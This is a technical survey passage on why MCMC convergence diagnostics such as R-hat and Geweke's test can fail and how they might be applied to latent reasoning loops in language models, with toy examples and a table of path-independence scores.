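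A region can also hold much of the probability and still contain almost none of the chains' starting points. *A slowly mixing Markov chain with implications for Gibbs sampling* (Matthews, 1993) gives an example known as the witch's hat, a narrow peak on a wide, flat brim. A Gibbs sampler redraws one coordinate at a time, given the current values of the others. Suppose the peak holds half the probability but spans only a tenth of the range in each of ten coordinates. A starting point drawn uniformly over the whole range has probability 10⁻¹⁰ of landing in the peak. The sampler can move from the brim into the peak only when the other nine coordinates are already within the peak's range, which is true at about one update in a billion. A thousand chains would produce similar samples from the brim and miss the half of the probability that lies in the peak.

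### A slow chain that looks settled

A sampler can mislead its user on ordinary problems too, not just contrived ones like the witch's hat. In *Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, Gelman and Rubin (1992) used the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, on a 100 × 100 grid. Each site points up or down, and neighbours tend to point the same way. They tracked the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 when all sites match and about 0 when every site is random. In theory, this correlation's stationary distribution is roughly normal, with a mean of nearly 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01.

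They ran a Gibbs sampler for 2,000 steps from a random grid. A plot of the first 500 steps seems to level off after about 300, but the next 1,500 steps show that the run had not settled by then. The full run seems to level off after about 1,000. Another run of 2,000 steps, starting from a correlation of 1, also seemed to settle, but at a higher value. Neither run alone showed any sign of a convergence problem.

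Gelman and Rubin call the example "not pathological", since the distribution of this quantity has a single peak and the sampler is merely slow. In a 2013 blog post, *A tale of two discussion papers*, Gelman pointed out that R-hat detects the problem immediately. That is true of these two runs, which started from opposite extremes. If both had started from random grids, they might have settled at similar values and passed the R-hat check.

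Slow mixing also affects samplers in scientific use. Woodard and Rosenthal, in *Convergence Rate of Markov Chain Methods for Genomic Motif Discovery*, analysed a simplified version of a popular Gibbs sampler that looks for repeated patterns in DNA where gene-regulating proteins may bind. Its rate of convergence falls exponentially with the length of the sequence whenever the data contain more than one true pattern, as biological data typically do, even though the sampler satisfies a very strong theoretical guarantee of convergence. A proof that a chain converges therefore helps little in practice without a usable bound on how long it takes.

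### Simulated faults

In these examples the chains had not covered the target. R-hat can also miss differences that are present in the draws. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each, gave one chain a third of the others' variance, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Split R-hat, without ranking or folding, was well under 1.1 every time.

They then used the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance, and shifted one of the four chains by two units. A shift of that size would be obvious with normal draws, but here split R-hat again stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. The version of R-hat that ranks and folds the draws detected both faults.

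The improved version also fails in some cases. Vehtari and colleagues fitted a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, in which one parameter measures how much the effects vary between schools. When this parameter is small, all eight effects must lie close together, so the sampler has to enter a narrow funnel, which it does badly. In a run with 1,000 draws per chain, the effective sample size for this parameter was 67, far below the recommended 400, so the test raised an alarm.

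They then ran each chain for 400,000 steps, discarded the first half and kept every 200th step of the rest, which again left 1,000 draws per chain. This time R-hat and effective sample size both failed to detect the problem. The estimated mean was still more than three standard deviations from the value they got by rewriting the model in a form that is easier to sample. All four chains had failed in much the same way to explore the narrowest part of the funnel. Keeping only every 200th step had removed the stretches where a chain sticks in one place, which normally reveal this fault. Rank plots still showed it.

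An acceptable R-hat also doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, point out that both variances in R-hat estimate the spread of the target, not the error of the average. They prefer to run the chain until the standard error of the average is small enough. In their example, the true value was 2. A chain of 1,000 steps from a sensible start gave 2.003, with a standard error of 0.055. The same sampler, run for 1,000 steps from a distant start, gave 13.06, with a standard error of 11.01. A few huge early draws can account for an error that large. The large standard error would have warned a user who had run only this one chain.

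### Stopping as soon as the test passes

Using a diagnostic to decide when to stop can distort the result even if the chain has already converged. In *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*, Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) studied a simple rule that averages successive batches of draws, stops when two consecutive averages nearly match, and reports the latest one. They assumed that every draw was already an independent sample from the target, so no warm-up was needed.

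If the rule requires two successive batch averages to match very closely, the reported average has a density proportional to f², where f is the probability density of a single batch average. Two averages are unlikely to match at a rare value, because both would have to land there. The result is the same if the user compares two parallel chains instead of successive batches.

For example, suppose two chains each produce an independent draw at every step, "dry" with probability 0.75 and "wet" with probability 0.25, and the user stops the first time they agree. At any step, both are dry with probability 0.5625 and both are wet with probability 0.0625, so the reported value is dry 90% of the time instead of 75%. Requiring more chains to agree increases the bias. If four chains must all agree, the reported value is dry about 99% of the time.

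If the target has a finite mean, larger batches shrink the errors in the mean and variance, but they don't always bring the distribution of the reported average closer to the correct one. If the draws are normal, the rule halves the variance of the reported average whatever the batch size.

Cowles and colleagues then tested a more realistic procedure on 300 Gibbs sampler chains that started in their stationary distributions, mixed quickly and ran for 1,000 steps. They applied four versions of Geweke's test. When a chain failed on either of two parameters, they cut off its early part and tested the rest, repeating this until it passed. Each version trimmed between 41 and 49 chains, although none needed trimming. Two independent tests at the 5% level on each chain would flag about 29 of the 300 by chance.

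In the trimmed chains, the mean squared error for one of the two parameters was 33% to 125% higher than in the full set of untrimmed chains. Having fewer draws explains part of this, since keeping 873 of 1,000 nearly independent draws, as two of the versions did on average, should raise the error by about 15%. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the test picks out unusual chains, which may have had larger errors before trimming. On a slowly mixing sampler, the mean squared errors were two to four times those in full runs, and intervals meant to cover 95% of the distribution were up to 3.5% too narrow.

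Their remedy is to separate the test from the estimate. The user runs the diagnostic on one or more pilot chains, chooses a warm-up length from them, and then makes a fresh run with that length fixed in advance. This takes extra computing time.

In *Revisiting the Gelman–Rubin Diagnostic*, Vats and Knudson describe R-hat as one of the most popular ways to decide when to stop a sampler, and they use better variance estimates to make the stopping time less erratic. The stopping rule still depends on the same draws as the estimate. So does the rule in Cetin and Celiktutan's robot controller, though any resulting bias did no visible harm on the two tasks where they compared the controller with fixed-length runs.

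### Why no efficient test works on every chain

Better statistics could repair some of these failures, but Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, give reasons to think that none can repair them all with a reasonable amount of computation. Their theorems cover every possible diagnostic.

In the version closest to practice, the diagnostic receives:

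- the chain's complete update rule, as a circuit that turns the current state and some random bits into the next state;
- a starting state and a time t;
- a correct upper bound on how long the chain takes to mix from any start.

The diagnostic must decide whether the chain is close to its stationary distribution by time t or still far from it at a later time, ct. "Close" means a total variation distance below 1/4 − δ, and "far" means one above 1/4 + δ. For chains in between, either answer counts as correct, which makes the task fairly lenient. Few practitioners have as much information about their chain as the diagnostic is given. A diagnostic is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the rule and of the two times, so an efficient diagnostic has time to run the chain until it has mixed.

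Even so, the problem is SZK-hard when the required gap between t and ct is not too large compared with the mixing bound. SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is the class of problems for which a powerful prover can convince a checker that the answer is yes while revealing essentially nothing else. An efficient algorithm for an SZK-hard problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

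The proof uses a chain that stores a value y and picks a random number from 1 to m at each step. After a 1, it draws the next y from a distribution A. After a 2, it draws y from a distribution B, and after any other number it leaves y unchanged. In the long run, y comes equally often from A and B. The chain starts as if it had just picked a 1, so its first new y comes from A, and for large m it usually keeps that value for many steps.

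If A and B are almost the same, the chain is close to stationary after one step. If they have no outcomes in common, its distance from stationarity is 1/2 after one step and shrinks only by a factor of (m − 2)/m with each further step. Testing convergence therefore means testing whether two programs produce the same distribution. The diagnostic can sample from both, but when the number of possible outcomes is extremely large, the two samples may share no outcome even if A and B are identical.

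If the diagnostic has to cover every starting state, the problem becomes coNP-hard, which researchers believe makes it harder still. A typical coNP problem is confirming that a logical formula has no solution. In this proof, the chain's states are all the ways of setting the formula's variables to true or false. The chain usually flips one variable or stays put, with equal probability, but it gets stuck for a long time at any setting that solves the formula.

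With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings. In one version of the construction, the chain mixes within a few hundred steps if there is no solution, but if it starts at a solution, it leaves with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000 per step. Certifying fast mixing from every start would therefore mean ruling out a single such sticky state among 10³⁰. The theorem matters to someone who needs that guarantee, but an ordinary user might not care, because the sticky state holds almost none of the stationary probability and missing it barely changes any average.

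The last version drops the bound on mixing time and allows t to be exponentially large. It is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that this version excludes many situations of practical interest and is mainly relevant to theoretical studies of very slow chains.

All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular chain is hard to diagnose. The conclusion that no efficient test exists also rests on standard but unproved conjectures.

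### A sampler that fools R-hat with near certainty

*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, October 2026) gives conditions under which R-hat almost always passes a wrong result. The sampler it studies draws each proposed state from one fixed distribution, regardless of where the chain is. Each state x has a weight w(x), the target's density divided by the proposal's density at x. The sampler moves from x to a proposed y with probability min(1, w(y)/w(x)) and otherwise stays at x.

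Brown's theorem compares the real target with a substitute that differs from it in a hidden region. It assumes that, as the dimension or the amount of data grows:

- outside the hidden region, the weights for the two targets are proportional to each other;
- the same sampler, aimed at the substitute, converges within the length of the run;
- the probability that any chain proposes a state in the hidden region during the run tends to zero;
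- the monitored quantity is bounded, keeps some variance under the substitute, and has a clearly different mean under the two targets.

Under these conditions, the probability that R-hat passes while every chain's average is wrong tends to 1. This holds for any fixed number of chains and any fixed threshold above 1, so tightening the cutoff from 1.1 to 1.01 would not prevent this failure.

The proof compares two runs of the sampler, one for each target, that use the same proposals and random numbers. Each decision to accept or reject a proposal depends only on a ratio of weights, and outside the hidden region this ratio is the same for both targets. Until a proposal lands in that region, the two runs produce identical output, so no test computed from the output can distinguish them.

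Brown also gives a lower bound on how often any such test passes when every chain is wrong, for runs of finite length. Suppose four chains each make 1,000 draws from the proposal, counting their starting points, and each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the hidden region. The chance that any of the 4,000 draws lands there is about 4%. Suppose also that, on the substitute, the test passes in 95% of runs and all four chains' averages are accurate in 99% of runs. Then on the real target, the test passes with all four averages wrong in at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90% of runs.

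In one of Brown's examples, the proposal and the target are normal distributions with the same spread, but their centres are one standard deviation apart in each of d coordinates. The sampler then needs roughly e^(d/2) steps, which is about 22,000 for 20 coordinates and 5 × 10²¹ for 100. A modest mismatch in every coordinate can therefore keep the sampler from reaching most of the target.

The theorem covers only this sampler, started from its own proposal distribution. Its central argument would also apply to any sampler whose moves do not depend on a region until it proposes or enters a state there. In the two-basin calculation, a chain can find the smaller region only by starting there. The tests can fail in Brown's setting even though every proposal gives the chain another chance to find a region it has missed.

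### What an alarm is worth

Statisticians still use the tests despite these results. Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, reviewed 13 of them and concluded that all can miss the kinds of failure they were designed to detect. Vehtari and colleagues concede that their improved R-hat "can be defeated too".

The argument for using the tests is that the worst cases are not typical. Gelman and Rubin argued that a method for routine use must at least work on examples like the Ising model, which they considered typical of the distributions people sample. Comparing chains started from dispersed points does work on that model. Vehtari and colleagues report that Stan users constantly post problems that would likely go unnoticed without comparing several chains.

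A diagnostic warning can also lead directly to a fix, such as a longer run. When Vehtari and colleagues fitted the eight-schools model with a Gibbs sampler, 1,000 steps gave an R-hat of 1.08 and an effective sample size of 59 for the troublesome parameter. Extending the run to 10,000 steps improved these values to 1.01 and 677.

Geyer accepts that diagnostics can find the kinds of problems a user already has in mind, but denies that they can find "unknown unknowns", such as a region nobody suspects exists.

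Passing the test is stronger evidence that a run is good when the test catches more of the failures that actually occur. Suppose 20% of runs have failed, and the test flags 80% of those and 5% of the good runs. A flagged run has an 80% chance of having failed, and a run that passes has a 5% chance, down from 20%. But if every failure comes from a hidden region of the kind Brown describes, the test flags bad runs only as often as good ones, and a run that passes still has a 20% chance of having failed.

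## Mathematical analysis: applying the diagnostics to a reasoning loop

The failures described so far all occurred in random samplers. Most latent reasoning loops are deterministic, so some of the assumptions behind the tests may not hold for them.

### Checking the assumptions

The tests assume that a chain keeps moving at random after it converges. A deterministic loop such as Huginn's is a Markov chain only in a formal sense, because its next state has probability 1. If the loop settles on a fixed point, its stationary distribution puts all the probability on that point and has zero variance. R-hat divides one estimate of that variance by another, so it becomes zero divided by zero when the loop has settled completely.

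The update rule also has to stay the same from step to step. Huginn's does, because the same four layers process the same input at every pass. The Equilibrium Reasoners of Huang and colleagues, which solve puzzles, have two hidden vectors and update one several times for each update of the other. Their update rule is fixed only if we count a whole round of these updates as one step and treat the pair of vectors as the state.

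The Markov property also depends on what counts as the state. In Huginn, the update of one token's vector can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the state is the vectors of all the tokens together. For a question of 100 tokens, that is 528,000 numbers.

Coconut's state has to include the whole growing context, because the same continuous thought could have different successors depending on what came before it. For example, suppose each number in a sequence is minus the number two places earlier. Starting with 1, 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, … A 1 is sometimes followed by 1 and sometimes by −1, so the state must include the last two numbers. Coconut's context gains a vector at every step and can never return to an earlier state, so it has no stationary distribution. An observer could still compute R-hat on the latest vectors, because the formula uses only means and variances,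 but no theorem would guarantee that the influence of the starting point fades.

Even when a reasoning loop has a stationary distribution, it may not be worth reaching. Statisticians choose a sampler's stationary distribution and report averages over many states, whereas training determines a loop's long-run behaviour only indirectly, and the model usually decodes just the last state. If a loop keeps alternating between two states, its long-run average is stable, but its answer depends on the step at which it stops.

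Short runs are another obstacle, since each chain needs about 50 effective draws for R-hat to fall to 1.01. Suppose four runs of 32 passes contained some randomness and had converged from the start, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive states that halved with each further step. Each run would hold about 11 effective draws, and R-hat would average about 1.05 even though the runs had converged. About five effective draws per chain are enough to pass at 1.1, so passing at that threshold is weak evidence of convergence. In one of Vats and Knudson's examples, R-hat was 1.0053 and the estimated distribution was still far from the truth.

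### Which numbers to track

Thousands of coordinates give thousands of R-hat values, which an observer needs to summarise. *Beyond Application End-Point Results* (2020), a study of specialised hardware for samplers, uses the percentage of variables with an R-hat below 1.1. An average or median can hide a problem. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026), a simulation study of software for analysing environmental exposures, found acceptable median diagnostics for one group of parameters, although at least one parameter in the group failed in many runs. Using the largest R-hat avoids this, but the largest of 5,280 noisy values will often exceed a strict threshold by chance.

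*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* warns that checking coordinates separately can also miss differences between chains in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose one chain alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Over four states per chain, each coordinate has the same mean and variance in both chains, so its R-hat is 0.87. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 in the first chain and always −1 in the second.

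R-hat is sometimes better computed on distances than on coordinates. *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views* (2026) represents the members of a network as points in a hidden space. Rotating all the points together changes their coordinates but makes no meaningful difference, so the study computes R-hat on the distances between pairs of points. Distances between token vectors would also be unaffected by a rotation that all the vectors share, like the harmless rotation in Park and Rusch's model.

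Some disagreement between chains remained in the network study even when they were compared by distances. In several simulated settings, the chains agreed on the main groupings, but 5–20% of the distances had an R-hat above 1.1 because the chains had settled into different local arrangements. All four chains also started from the same values, so agreement among them would not have shown that the starting point no longer affected the results.

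### Toy loops without noise

We can see how these mismatches affect R-hat in loops whose state is a single number. The figures for these loops follow from the ordinary, unsplit R-hat formula for two chains, not from a published study, and readers can check them by hand or with a few lines of code.

The update (z + 1)/2 halves the distance to its fixed point, 1. One run starts at 0 and the other at 2, so they approach 1 from opposite sides. Take any four successive states, and let c be the distance from 1 at the first of them. The four distances are c, c/2, c/4 and c/8. Then:

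- each run's mean is 0.469c away from 1, on its own side;
- the variance within each run is 0.150c²;
- the variance of the two means is 0.439c².

R-hat is √(3/4 + 0.439c²/0.150c²), or 1.92, for the first four states. Because the c² cancels, R-hat is the same after 40 discarded steps, when the two runs differ by about two trillionths. Discarding a warm-up period doesn't help because the variance within the runs shrinks as fast as the variance between them.

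R-hat depends on where the runs started, not on how close they are to the fixed point. If they start at 2 and 2.5, on the same side of the fixed point, R-hat is 0.93 for every window of four states, including the first, when neither run is close to settling.

Replacing the states with their ranks does not solve the problem, because the order of the eight states is the same in every window and R-hat from the ranked values is always 2.06. Splitting the runs raises ordinary R-hat to 2.55. A longer window that includes the start lowers R-hat, but the window needs about 250 states to reach 1.01, while the loop is within 0.001 of its fixed point after ten updates.

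Eventually the computer rounds both runs to exactly 1, and R-hat becomes 0/0. This happens after 54 updates with standard double-precision numbers and after nine with bfloat16, a less precise format common in language models.

R-hat has no agreed value in this case. Brown sets it to infinity whenever the within-chain variance is zero, while *Beyond Application End-Point Results* treats the original statistic as undefined. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* marks it as not applicable for a parameter the model holds at 1. These conventions are reasonable for samplers, where a frozen quantity is usually fixed on purpose or a sign of a problem. But a reasoning loop may freeze because it has finished, and Brown's convention would then give it the worst possible score.

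A cycle causes the opposite error. Let s be 1 when z is positive and −1 when it is negative. The update −(z + s)/2 ends up alternating between 1 and −1. Two runs that are out of step with each other have the same mean over four states, so R-hat is 0.87, its lowest possible value. Effective sample size is also misleading. If noise makes the cycle slightly irregular, so that the correlation between states changes sign at every step and shrinks by 1% each time, each state counts as about 199 independent draws. That count is correct for estimating the long-run average, but it does not measure whether the last state is stable.

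Without the minus sign, the update (z + s)/2 has attractors at 1 and −1, and runs started at 2 and −2 settle at different ones. The distance between the runs stays near 2 while the variation within each run vanishes, so R-hat roughly doubles with every discarded step. It is 5.4 over the first four states, about 3,700 after ten discarded steps and 3.8 million after 20. Runs started at 2 and 2.5 both end at 1. R-hat is then 0.93, and nothing in the output suggests a second attractor.

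In *Exact Schur-Sylvester Dimensionality Reductions for Non-Smooth Stochastic Complexity and Manifold Sampling*, Lau and Choi (2026) observed this kind of explosion in a real sampler. They tracked a complexity score for several statistical models across four chains. One model, Group Lasso, keeps or drops variables in groups, and its score changes only when the set of kept groups changes. Each chain got stuck with its initial set, so the variance within chains fell below 10⁻¹². R-hat ranged from about 207,000 to 1.15 million across three problem sizes, and rank-normalised R-hat was infinite.

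Lau and Choi describe the inflated ordinary R-hat values as a numerical artefact, but they interpret the infinite ranked R-hat as a sign that the chains were truly trapped. The effective sample size of 1 they report for these chains supports the second interpretation and contradicts their statement that the Group Lasso sampler is exceptionally efficient. The R-hat warning was justified in this case, although the size of the values meant little.

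The table compares these loops with two others, one that drifts and one that ignores its input. The three middle columns describe loops without noise. Their R-hat covers four states after 20 discarded updates. At the last of those states, the residual is the larger of the two runs' residuals, and the gap is the distance between the runs. The last column gives a typical R-hat over 100 states, also after 20 discarded updates, when every update adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

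| Loop and update | Starts | R-hat, no noise | Residual | Gap between runs | R-hat, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles: (z + 1)/2 | 0 and 2 | 1.92 | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 |
| Cycles: −(z + s)/2 | 2 and −2 | 0.87 | 2 | 2 | 0.995 |
| Two attractors: (z + s)/2 | 2 and −2 | 3.8 million | Below 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 124 |
| Two attractors, starts in one basin | 2 and 2.5 | 0.93 | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 |
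| Drifts: z + 0.01 | 0 and 2 | 110 | 0.01 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Ignores its input: z/2 + 1 | 1 and 3 | 1.92 | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 |

Without noise, the residual and the gap are more useful than R-hat. Together they distinguish the settling loop from the cycle, the drift and the runs that reach different attractors, while R-hat wrongly indicates that the settling loop has not converged and that the cycle has. None of the measurements can reveal an attractor that no run has reached, or distinguish a loop that has settled properly from one that ignores its input.

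Splitting the runs is still useful for the drifting loop. Over 10,000 states, both runs cover almost the same range, and ordinary R-hat falls to 1.001, but split R-hat is about 2.24.

### What noise changes

With noise, the settling loop keeps fluctuating around 1, with a standard deviation of √(0.01²/(1 − 1/4)), or about 0.0115. The difference due to the starting points still halves at every step, but the variation within each run no longer shrinks with it. After 20 updates that difference is only about two millionths, and R-hat behaves as it would for an ordinary sampler. It is typically about 1.01 over 100 states and gets closer to 1 in longer runs. Over only four states it is still typically about 1.24, so many steps are needed even with noise.

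If the noise added at each update has a standard deviation of 0.01, R-hat cannot detect differences between runs much smaller than 0.01. Less noise makes smaller differences detectable, but the loop then needs more steps before the starting gap is lost in the fluctuations. Too much noise can change the behaviour under study. In the two-attractor loop, noise of 0.01 is far too weak to push a run from one attractor to the other, and R-hat stays near 124. With noise of 0.5, runs would cross often, and R-hat would approach 1 over a long run even though the last state could be near either attractor.

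Noise doesn't fix the other problems in the table. The cycle still passes, and so does the loop that ignores its input, which now scores 1.01, the same as the loop that works.

### Monitoring optimisers

The optimisers used in variational inference are a practical example of an iterative computation with enough noise for R-hat to work. Variational inference approximates a complicated probability distribution by adjusting the parameters of a simpler one. The optimiser makes these adjustments using random estimates of the best direction. With a fixed step size, it eventually fluctuates around a solution instead of stopping there, much like the noisy settling loop.

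*Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2020) treats the optimiser's successive parameter values as a Markov chain. The method computes split R-hat for each parameter over the most recent 100 updates. Once the largest R-hat falls below 1.1, the method starts averaging the later parameter values, and it stops when the average is precise enough.

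The usual rule stops when the objective function barely changes. On a regression model of the Boston dataset, it stopped after 2,100 updates, with an error of 0.02 in the estimated mean. The new procedure ran for 5,900 updates, with an error of 0.003 for the last parameter values and 0.001 for the average. The improvement came from the longer run and the averaging together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of R-hat.

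Most of these experiments used a single run, and R-hat can be computed from one run by splitting it in half. But when Dhaka and colleagues ran four optimisers in parallel on a small neural network, the largest R-hat was 4.8 because the runs had reached different solutions, which a single run could not have revealed. The network's approximation had 7,951 parameters, more than the 5,280 numbers in one of Huginn's token vectors, so the size of the state alone does not rule out checking every coordinate.

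Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust, Automated, and Accurate Black-box Variational Inference*, extended the method by keeping the step size fixed until R-hat indicates that the parameters have become stationary, then reducing it and repeating the process. Fixing the step size between reductions keeps the update rule constant, as the Markov chain theory requires. They also let the number of recent updates used for R-hat vary, since difficult or high-dimensional problems may need many more than 100. Reducing the step size too early can make the optimisation ten or more times slower.

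The approach has not become the default choice. *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference* (Campbell, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 optimisers on 1,092 problems, including 16 combinations that used a step-size tuner from this line of work or a new version of it that needs less memory. None of the 16 was among the five recommended optimisers, although those five were chosen partly for ease of implementation. The original tuner often ran out of memory because it stores the whole history of the run.

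A latent loop has a similar memory requirement. Four runs of 32 passes, with 5,280 numbers per token, produce about 676,000 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token text would need about 1.4 gigabytes. Running means and variances would take much less space, but rank-normalising requires all the values.

### Other borrowed tests

A test can also be too sensitive for its purpose. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland et al., 2025) studies how small transformers switch between two ways of solving a problem during training. It estimates the complexity of each solution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps around the network's trained weights. The study ran eight chains for each saved version of the network and kept 1,500 draws from each.

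Most of the chains appeared far from converged on Geweke's test, with values well outside the usual range of −2 to 2. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to tightly clustered draws, which made the test sensitive to trivial trends. For example, suppose 1,500 independent draws have a mean near 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the early and late means differ by 0.005. Geweke's statistic is then about 5.6 in absolute value, although the means differ by only half a percent.

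They set aside the extreme Geweke values and instead used R-hat, visual inspection, and the difference between the late and early means as a percentage of the overall mean. This percentage was below 1% for 16 of 25 saved networks and below 2% for 22. The other three also looked less converged in the plots. The percentage works for a quantity whose mean is well away from zero, but it would be unstable for a hidden coordinate whose mean is close to zero.

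The noise-free settling loop triggers the same false alarm. Over any 20 successive states, Geweke's statistic has an absolute value of about 3.0 if the standard errors are calculated as if the states were independent, even when the remaining movement is far too small to affect an answer.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced R-hat with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. They had language models repeatedly rewrite a text to change one concept in it, and recorded the combinations of concepts that appeared. After each round, they used the KL divergence to measure how much the distribution of all combinations so far had changed.

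The R-hat formula uses only the draws, so their appendix is mistaken in stating that R-hat requires knowledge of the target distribution. Their main text gives a better reason for avoiding it: they ran only one chain from each original text. Chains from different texts would be comparable only if they were all supposed to reach the same distribution.

They also noted that their measure, the KL divergence, falls as samples accumulate whether or not the process has stabilised, because each new round has less weight. They therefore compared the measured values with two calculated curves, one for new samples that repeat the existing distribution and one for samples that are all new combinations. The measured values began near the second curve and moved towards the first.

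The same problem arises when monitoring the running average of a latent state, which can appear to settle even if the loop never does. If a loop alternates between 1 and 9, its running average changes by only 0.04 at step 100, while the state still changes by 8.

Another option is to train a diagnostic on examples. *Learning on-the-fly quasi-stationarity diagnostics from low-dimensional surrogates* (2026) studies simulations of systems that stay in one region for a long time before escaping, and aims to detect when a system's behavior no longer depends on how it entered the region. R-hat failed to detect this in time on 9.7% of simulated trajectories with a tolerance of 0.1, and on 50% with a tolerance of 0.05. A trained neural network failed on 0.3% and 1% at its own looser and stricter settings. These tests used the same range of systems as the training data. A learned monitor for reasoning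 loops would also need examples with known outcomes, and its accuracy on unfamiliar problems would be uncertain.

### A control for collapse

The tests above compare runs on a single input, so they cannot show whether the state depends on the input. Detecting this kind of collapse requires comparing runs on different inputs. The following control is a calculation similar to the toy loops and does not come from a published test.

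Choose several inputs with different correct answers, and run the loop on each from M fresh random starts. Then calculate two quantities from the final states:

- the spread across starts, which is the variance among runs on the same input, averaged over the inputs;
- the spread across inputs, which is the variance of the inputs' mean states.

For vectors, squared distances take the place of squared differences, so each spread is a single number however many coordinates there are.

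If the loop's final state doesn't depend on the input, all the final states come from one distribution. The mean of M independent runs has 1/M of the variance of a single run, so the ratio of the spread across inputs to the spread across starts should average about 1/M, or 0.25 with four starts per input. If the state does depend on the input, the ratio should be larger.

The toy loops show how large the difference can be when the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the starting points have a variance of 1. A healthy loop with the update (z + x)/2 settles at x. After ten updates, the spread across inputs is about 2.5 and the spread across starts is about one millionth, so the ratio is about 2.6 million. For the collapsed loop z/2 + 1, both spreads shrink together and the ratio stays near 0.25. The cancellation that made R-hat useless for a settling loop is harmless here, at least until rounding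 makes both spreads exactly zero, so an observer should look at the two spreads as well as their ratio.

The ratio also varies by chance. The ratio times M is the F statistic from analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing groups. If the states are roughly normally distributed, a collapsed loop tested on 20 inputs with four starts each would produce an F statistic above 1.8 less than 5% of the time.

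The calculation resembles nested R-hat, but the groups are inputs instead of shared starting points. A large nested R-hat is a warning that the starting point still matters, whereas a working loop should produce a large value here.

The ratio can be low even when the loop has not collapsed. If half the runs of the square-root recipe start from negative guesses, the average result is 0 for every x, so the spread across inputs is zero. The starting guess determines only the sign of each result, and the size still depends on x. Grouping the runs that agree before comparing inputs would avoid this error.

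A high ratio can also be misleading. Looped models such as Huginn receive the input again at every pass, so a loop that only copied its input into the state would have a very high ratio without computing anything. Differences in wording or topic could also raise the ratio. Inputs that differ only in the detail that determines the answer, such as one number in a maths problem, make a misleading ratio less likely but do not rule out copying.

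The control also cannot detect the other kind of collapse, in which the state depends on the input but the answer does not depend on the state. Detecting this collapse requires an intervention, such as replacing the state with one from a different problem and checking whether the answer changes.

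## Controlled experiments: restarting a loop from many starting points

R-hat compares runs that start in different places. Researchers have made the same comparison on latent loops with simpler measures. They run a loop several times on the same input, each time from a different starting point, and check whether the runs end in the same place. Most of these loops are small models that solve puzzles with known answers, so researchers can also check whether runs that agree tend to be right.

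Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied equilibrium models, looped networks that search for a fixed point of a learned update. One of their two main tasks was prefix sum, in which the network outputs, for each position in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The other was finding the path through a maze. They trained the networks on strings of 32 bits and mazes of 9 × 9 squares, then tested them on longer strings and larger mazes, which take more steps to solve. They hypothesized that a network benefits more from extra steps if its loop is path independent.

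### Swapping end states

Their measure, the Asymptotic Alignment score, uses the end states of other inputs as starting points. For two inputs, the calculation is:

1. Run the loop on each input from the usual start, often a vector of zeros, and save both end states.
2. Swap the end states, so that each input now starts from the state the loop reached on the other, and run the loop again.
3. For each input, calculate the cosine similarity between the new end state and the saved one.
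4. Average the results.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Anil and colleagues chose it over distance because it has no units. If one network's states are twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, both networks get the same score. Anil and colleagues used ten starting points per input in their main experiments.

The swap is a demanding test, because each run begins at the solution to a different problem. Even so, a loop can score 1 without being path independent. For example, when the square-root recipe starts at 1, it reaches 3 for input 9 and 4 for input 16. After the swap, the run for 9 starts at 4 and returns to 3, and the run for 16 starts at 3 and returns to 4. The score is 1, but every start was positive, so no run reached the other attractors, −3 and −4. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures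 they considered can verify path independence from every possible start.

Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high when all states share a large common part. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, even if the answer depends entirely on the second coordinate. A collapsed loop such as z/2 + 1, which converges to 2 for every input, gets a perfect score. Anil and colleagues exclude such constant functions from their analysis.

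To test the score itself, they used an optimiser to search for the starting state that would make the end state point as far as possible from the usual one. They did this for 500 examples per network, using 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

| Network | Usual score | Usual accuracy | Score from worst start | Accuracy from worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
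| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sum, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sum, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

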